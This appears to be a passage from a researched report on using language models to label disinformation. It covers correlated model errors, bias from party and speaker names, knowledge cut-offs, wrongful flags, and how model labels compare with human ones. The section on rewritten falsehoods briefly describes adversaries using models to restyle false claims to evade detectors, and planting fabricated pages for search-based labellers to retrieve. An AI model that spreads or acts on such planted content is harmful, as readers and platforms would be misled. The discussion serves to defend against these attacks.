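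Model labels can still help with testing if the team uses human labels to correct the accuracy estimate. Suppose a classifier agrees with the model's labels on 94% of 25,000 posts that it didn't train on. On the 1,000 audited posts, it agrees with the model on 94% and with people on 90%. The corrected accuracy is 94% + (90% − 94%), or 90%. The 1,000 human labels correct for the model's errors, and the large set narrows the margin of error if the classifier tends to agree with the model on the same posts where it agrees with people.

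## Errors that a model repeats across a whole dataset

When 34 crowd workers label a collection, their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. A single language model makes the same kinds of mistake throughout. If it takes a common piece of sarcasm literally, it does so on every similar post, and a larger collection only repeats the mistake more often.

Majority voting among three annotators who are each 80% accurate raises accuracy to 89.6%, as calculated earlier, only if their errors are independent. If all three always err on the same posts, accuracy stays at 80%. If they share one answer on a random half of the posts and judge the other half independently, the vote is right 84.8% of the time.

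Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on a related task, general multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, as did pairs of highly accurate models, even from different companies. A vote among the three strongest models may therefore improve accuracy less than their separate scores suggest.

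The researchers also used models to grade other models. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it made the same ones. Shared mistakes are harder to notice with yes/no labels, because two models that are wrong about the same post always give the same label.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did so on six others. Flaws in the test caused some of this agreement, which is another reason to have a person recheck labels that several models contradict.

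### Party, speaker and source

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested whether naming a party in a sentence changes the label a language model gives it. They reused an experiment in which ten people had judged 200 sentences on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The original researchers had removed the party names and then added one at random, or none. "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could appear with "Freedomites" in place of "Greens". Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same sentences and instructions to two OpenAI models and two Llama models.

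People rated sentences more positively when they carried the Greens' name and more negatively when they carried that of the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect on people's ratings. The models' ratings shifted in the same directions for the Greens and the Freedom Party, but they also shifted for both centrist parties. The Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points for people and 46 for the models.

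Part of that gap may come from the method, because the regression measures each shift against the annotators' inconsistency and the models were very consistent. A simpler version, which doesn't adjust for the content of each sentence, puts the models' shift at 14 points. The result for the centre-left party is harder to explain this way, since the estimated effect on people was zero. These were 2024 models judging stance, a task related to labelling disinformation. A party's name can be a fair clue to what a vague sentence means, though it is a poor clue to whether a claim is true.

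Some models often don't answer when a prompt names a politician. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports a test in which four models judged whether 3,547 statements by American politicians were true or false, with and without the speaker's name and party. Naming the speaker slightly improved the accuracy of GPT-4 and Gemini. But when the prompt gave both name and party, one model answered only 15% of the time, judging 7.4% of the Democrats' statements and 20.6% of the Republicans'. A training set made from its answers would contain about four Republican statements for every Democratic one, compared with three for every two in the original collection.

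*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models assessed the same texts differently depending on whether the prompt attributed them to a particular AI model or to a person of a given nationality. Models that search the web have a further source of political lean. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited reliable outlets whose audiences lean left, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They could not tell whether this came from the models, the search system or a link between the outlets' reliability and politics.

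Human annotators' politics matter as well. In the election study by Wang and colleagues, ideology was most strongly associated with use of the label "speculation". Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.27 for "speculation" and 0.06 for "conspiracy". Centrists used "speculation" most, so the weak left-to-right trend understates how much ideology mattered. However, the statistical tests treated about 3,000 judgements by the 34 workers as independent, which makes the pattern seem more certain than it is.

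Annotators' own politics may matter less than the speaker's. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no significant effect of crowd workers' affiliation on how they rated the truth of Australian political statements (p = 0.232). However, the workers overrated the truth of Labor Party statements and underrated that of Liberal Party statements, even though they were probably unfamiliar with both parties.

### Remembered verdicts and new claims

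A model trained on old news can recognise an old claim and recall whether it proved true. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to separate this recall from judgement. They had models label AVeriTeC claims, most of them from 2020, as true or false without evidence, first as written and then with dates and the names of people, places and organisations replaced by placeholders. A model that judged by a claim's wording should give much the same answer both times. As a control they used GPT-2 XL, whose training text ended in 2017, before nearly all the claims.

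| Model | Training text includes 2020 | True claims recognised, names shown | True claims recognised, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42% | 13% |
| phi-4 | Yes | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-2 XL | No | 39% | 69% |

Qwen's accuracy fell only slightly when the names were removed, from 71.0% to 67.8%, because it called more of the false claims false. Always answering "false" would have scored 67.9%. A team that looked only at accuracy would have missed the change in its answers.

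The experiment shows that the two newer models depended heavily on names, but it probably overstates how much of this dependence came from remembering the outcome. Hiding names also removes ordinary background knowledge, and sometimes changes the meaning. In one example the software labelled COVID-19 as a person, which turned a claim about a Russian vaccine into one about a country's vaccine to fight "PERSON_1". GPT-2 XL is a weak control because, even with the names shown, it scored lower than always giving the same answer would.

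A search can bring in another kind of hindsight by returning pages published after the claim. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen either all the evidence from the AVeriTeC collection or only the pages they could date to before the claim. Accuracy was 75.3% with no evidence, 78.2% with the earlier pages and 84.4% with all of them. They found no earlier page for just over half of the claims, and for those, using all the pages raised accuracy by 9.0 points. For the rest it raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and even this may overstate the effect of hindsight, because the restricted version also left out pages with no recoverable date. On a second collection, where 91% of the retrieved evidence predated the claims, the restriction made no difference.

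A model can't recall events from after its training text ends, a point known as its knowledge cut-off. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% on claims from before 2024 to 48.7% on claims from 2025 onwards, though the recent claims may also have been harder. Rothermel and colleagues made a broader comparison, scoring each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (sound) and squaring the difference between the model's score and the reference. A complete reversal gives an error of 4, and always answering 0, for "don't know", gives an error of roughly 1. The average error of eight models without search rose from about 0.6 before their cut-offs to above 0.8 after them. The growing share of video doesn't explain the rise, which also appeared in text-only claims.

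Search tools greatly reduced some models' errors. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly sorted 62% of claims from early 2026 into three classes from memory, and 90% with a search tool. GPT-5.2 went from 42% to 77%. GPT-4o reached only 60% with search, and its average error didn't improve, so a model that has a search tool may not use it well.

A model can also check some new claims using old facts. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims that fact-checkers published in the last quarter of 2025. They had each of six models write a fact-check from memory and compared the evidence in it with the evidence in the published article. Depending on the model, the evidence overlapped strongly for between 17% and 29% of the claims. One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a Senate run for 2028. A model can reject the candidacy using his date of birth and the minimum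 age for senators, both old facts.

The models then checked all the claims with web search. Every model did better on the claims it could largely answer from memory. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a macro-F1 of 61.2 out of 100 on those claims and 49.9 on the others. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference could be due to chance. No model scored above 56 on the 154 claims that were new to all six, but only 19 of those claims were true, so these macro-F1 scores are imprecise.

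A model can legitimately use old facts to judge a new claim, and a remembered verdict does no harm when a team wants correct training labels for old posts. Remembered verdicts become a problem when a team tests a model on old claims and expects the same accuracy on this week's. The gold set should therefore consist of claims newer than the model's cut-off, with any search limited to pages older than each claim.

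### Languages with little text

There is less evidence on language than on time. Rothermel and colleagues' collection covers 54 languages, but 39% of its claims are in English, 11% in Spanish and 6% in Hindi. With search, Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same average error on English claims (0.172) as on all others together (0.188), while GPT-5.2 had a much lower error on English claims (0.261) than on the others (0.393). Without search, GPT-5.2 did about equally badly on both groups, so its search tool may find less outside English, or the model may use the results less well.

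A model can label a small language badly with little effect on its average error across all non-English languages. Suppose a language supplies 1% of the non-English claims and the model does no better on it than always answering "don't know", with an error of 1. If the error is 0.18 elsewhere, the average rises only to 0.188. Borenstein and colleagues chose their seven languages because they were common among Community Notes, so their study leaves out smaller languages. A team working in one of those languages can't assume that a multilingual model labels it well. The team needs its own gold set, but fact-checkers and annotators for these languages are usually scarce.

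### Rewritten falsehoods

People who spread disinformation can adapt to a detector. Wei and colleagues survey studies in which language models rewrite misleading texts, keeping the false claim but changing the style, emotional tone and signs of credibility. Detectors that rely on these surface features then miss the false claim. The survey gives no single figure for how much detection declines. The detectors trained on ISOT would be easy to fool, since a rewritten falsehood could include the words they associate with real news.

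Uniform labelling makes this worse. Human moderators notice different things, so a disguised falsehood that gets past one may be caught by the next. A disguise that gets past a single classifier will work on every near-identical copy until someone retrains the classifier.

Machine-written text may also be harder to judge, although the best comparison here is limited. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models rate the credibility of texts on a scale from 1 to 7. The two models in both halves of the study rated credible news about 2.1 points above false claims from fact-checkers' archives. They rated genuine public information only 0.4 and 0.6 points above misleading-sounding texts that other models had written. But when two people audited 150 of the machine-written texts, they found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false, so the small gap is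 not evidence that models miss machine-written lies. It does show that the models rated fluent, plausible text highly whether or not anyone could verify it.

Labelling with evidence protects against a change of style, because the claim can still be checked, but it gives an adversary other targets. Wei and colleagues describe fabricated pages placed where a search system will retrieve them, and misleading comments around a post that distort the signals some detectors use. A team that lets a model search should store the links behind each label, so that the team can find and redo the affected labels if a source turns out to be planted.

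### Wrongful flags

Models often make more mistakes on true claims than on false ones. The table gives the average errors that Rothermel and colleagues measured on the claims from early 2026, on the scale where a complete reversal counts as an error of 4.

| Model | Sound claims, no search | False or misleading claims, no search | Sound claims, with search | False or misleading claims, with search |
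|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.21 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.18 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.06 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

A model that completely reversed its judgement of 30% of the sound claims and judged the rest perfectly would have an error of 1.21. Without search, all four models leaned towards calling claims false, but Claude and Gemma no longer did once they had search, so the lean is not inevitable. A language model wrote most of the sound claims by correcting false ones, and ordinary accurate posts may be easier to recognise.

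The average rate of wrongful flags doesn't show who receives them. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of accurate posts. If the mistakes are random, someone who writes 50 accurate posts a year can expect one flag. If the classifier instead flags every post about a real vaccine side effect, and those posts make up 2% of accurate posts, the overall rate is the same, but a patient who posts about the side effect weekly gets about 50 flags a year and people who never mention it get none. In the TikTok study, complaints about border policy drew false alarms in a similar way.

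Whether a flag is wrongful can also change with the evidence. According to Lu and Setiawan, Facebook removed posts in April 2020 saying that COVID-19 had been manufactured in a laboratory. It allowed them again on 27 May 2021, after people had begun to take the idea of a laboratory leak seriously. A classifier trained on the 2020 labels would have kept flagging such posts until someone replaced those labels.

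A wrong verdict affects readers as well as the person who posted. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes two experiments in which 705 Americans discussed headlines with chatbots. People trusted false headlines less and true ones more afterwards, whether or not the chatbot shared their politics. They also changed their minds when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive.

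### Dependence on the same fact-checkers

Some shared errors come from the fact-checkers whose verdicts the models learned from or look up. In DeVerna and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's search models cited PolitiFact most often, and FactCheck.org and Snopes were also among their top sources. In Rothermel and colleagues' collection, the news agency AFP supplied 24.8% of the claims, and no other organisation supplied more than 6%. If one of these organisations makes a mistake or rarely covers a subject, several models can have the same error or gap. When the models have all found the same article, a vote among them adds little to one model's verdict.

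The models in those tests did well mainly when they could copy a published verdict, so this dependence also limits what they can do on their own. Because many fact-checkers are losing income, new claims may increasingly lack a published verdict.

### Whether people have the same faults

Defenders of model labels reply that human labels contain these errors too and that nobody notices them. The evidence supports much of this. Party names influenced the human coders in the Austrian experiment, and the speaker's party influenced the crowd in the Australian one. Professionals also disagree with one another. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a study by Renault and colleagues in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok-3, the model behind X's chatbot, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, but the sample is too small for that difference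 to be meaningful.

The reply is weaker on whether errors cancel out. Suppose annotators differ from a careful verdict partly for shared reasons, such as a vague guideline, and partly for individual ones. If these two parts typically shift the share of posts flagged by 3 and 8 percentage points, the typical error of a collection divided equally among n annotators is

√(3² + 8² ÷ n)

This error is 8.5 points with one annotator and 3.3 with 34, and hiring more people never removes the 3 points that annotators share. A single model is like a single annotator however many posts it labels, and a second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. In the election study, each worker labelled about 88 posts on average, while each model labelled all 97,696. Many small datasets depend on one expert and have the same problem.

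Systematic errors are easier to detect in models than in human coders. Vallejo Vera and Driggers showed every model all 200 sentences under all five conditions and repeated the test ten times. Each human coder saw a sentence only once, because coders would have noticed the repetition. A team can run a similar test on its own prompt by swapping the party, speaker or outlet and counting the labels that change. At current prices, 1,000 such labels cost six dollars or less.

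Swapping names can't reveal an error that a model makes whichever name appears, such as treating a false claim about a vaccine as true or misreading posts in one language. Finding such errors requires human labels for each group that matters, because a small random audit of the whole collection will contain few posts from any one group. Measuring a group's error rate to within 5 percentage points takes up to 380 labels. Covering five subjects in two languages, or ten groups, would take up to 3,800, the size of the human-labelled training set in the TikTok study.
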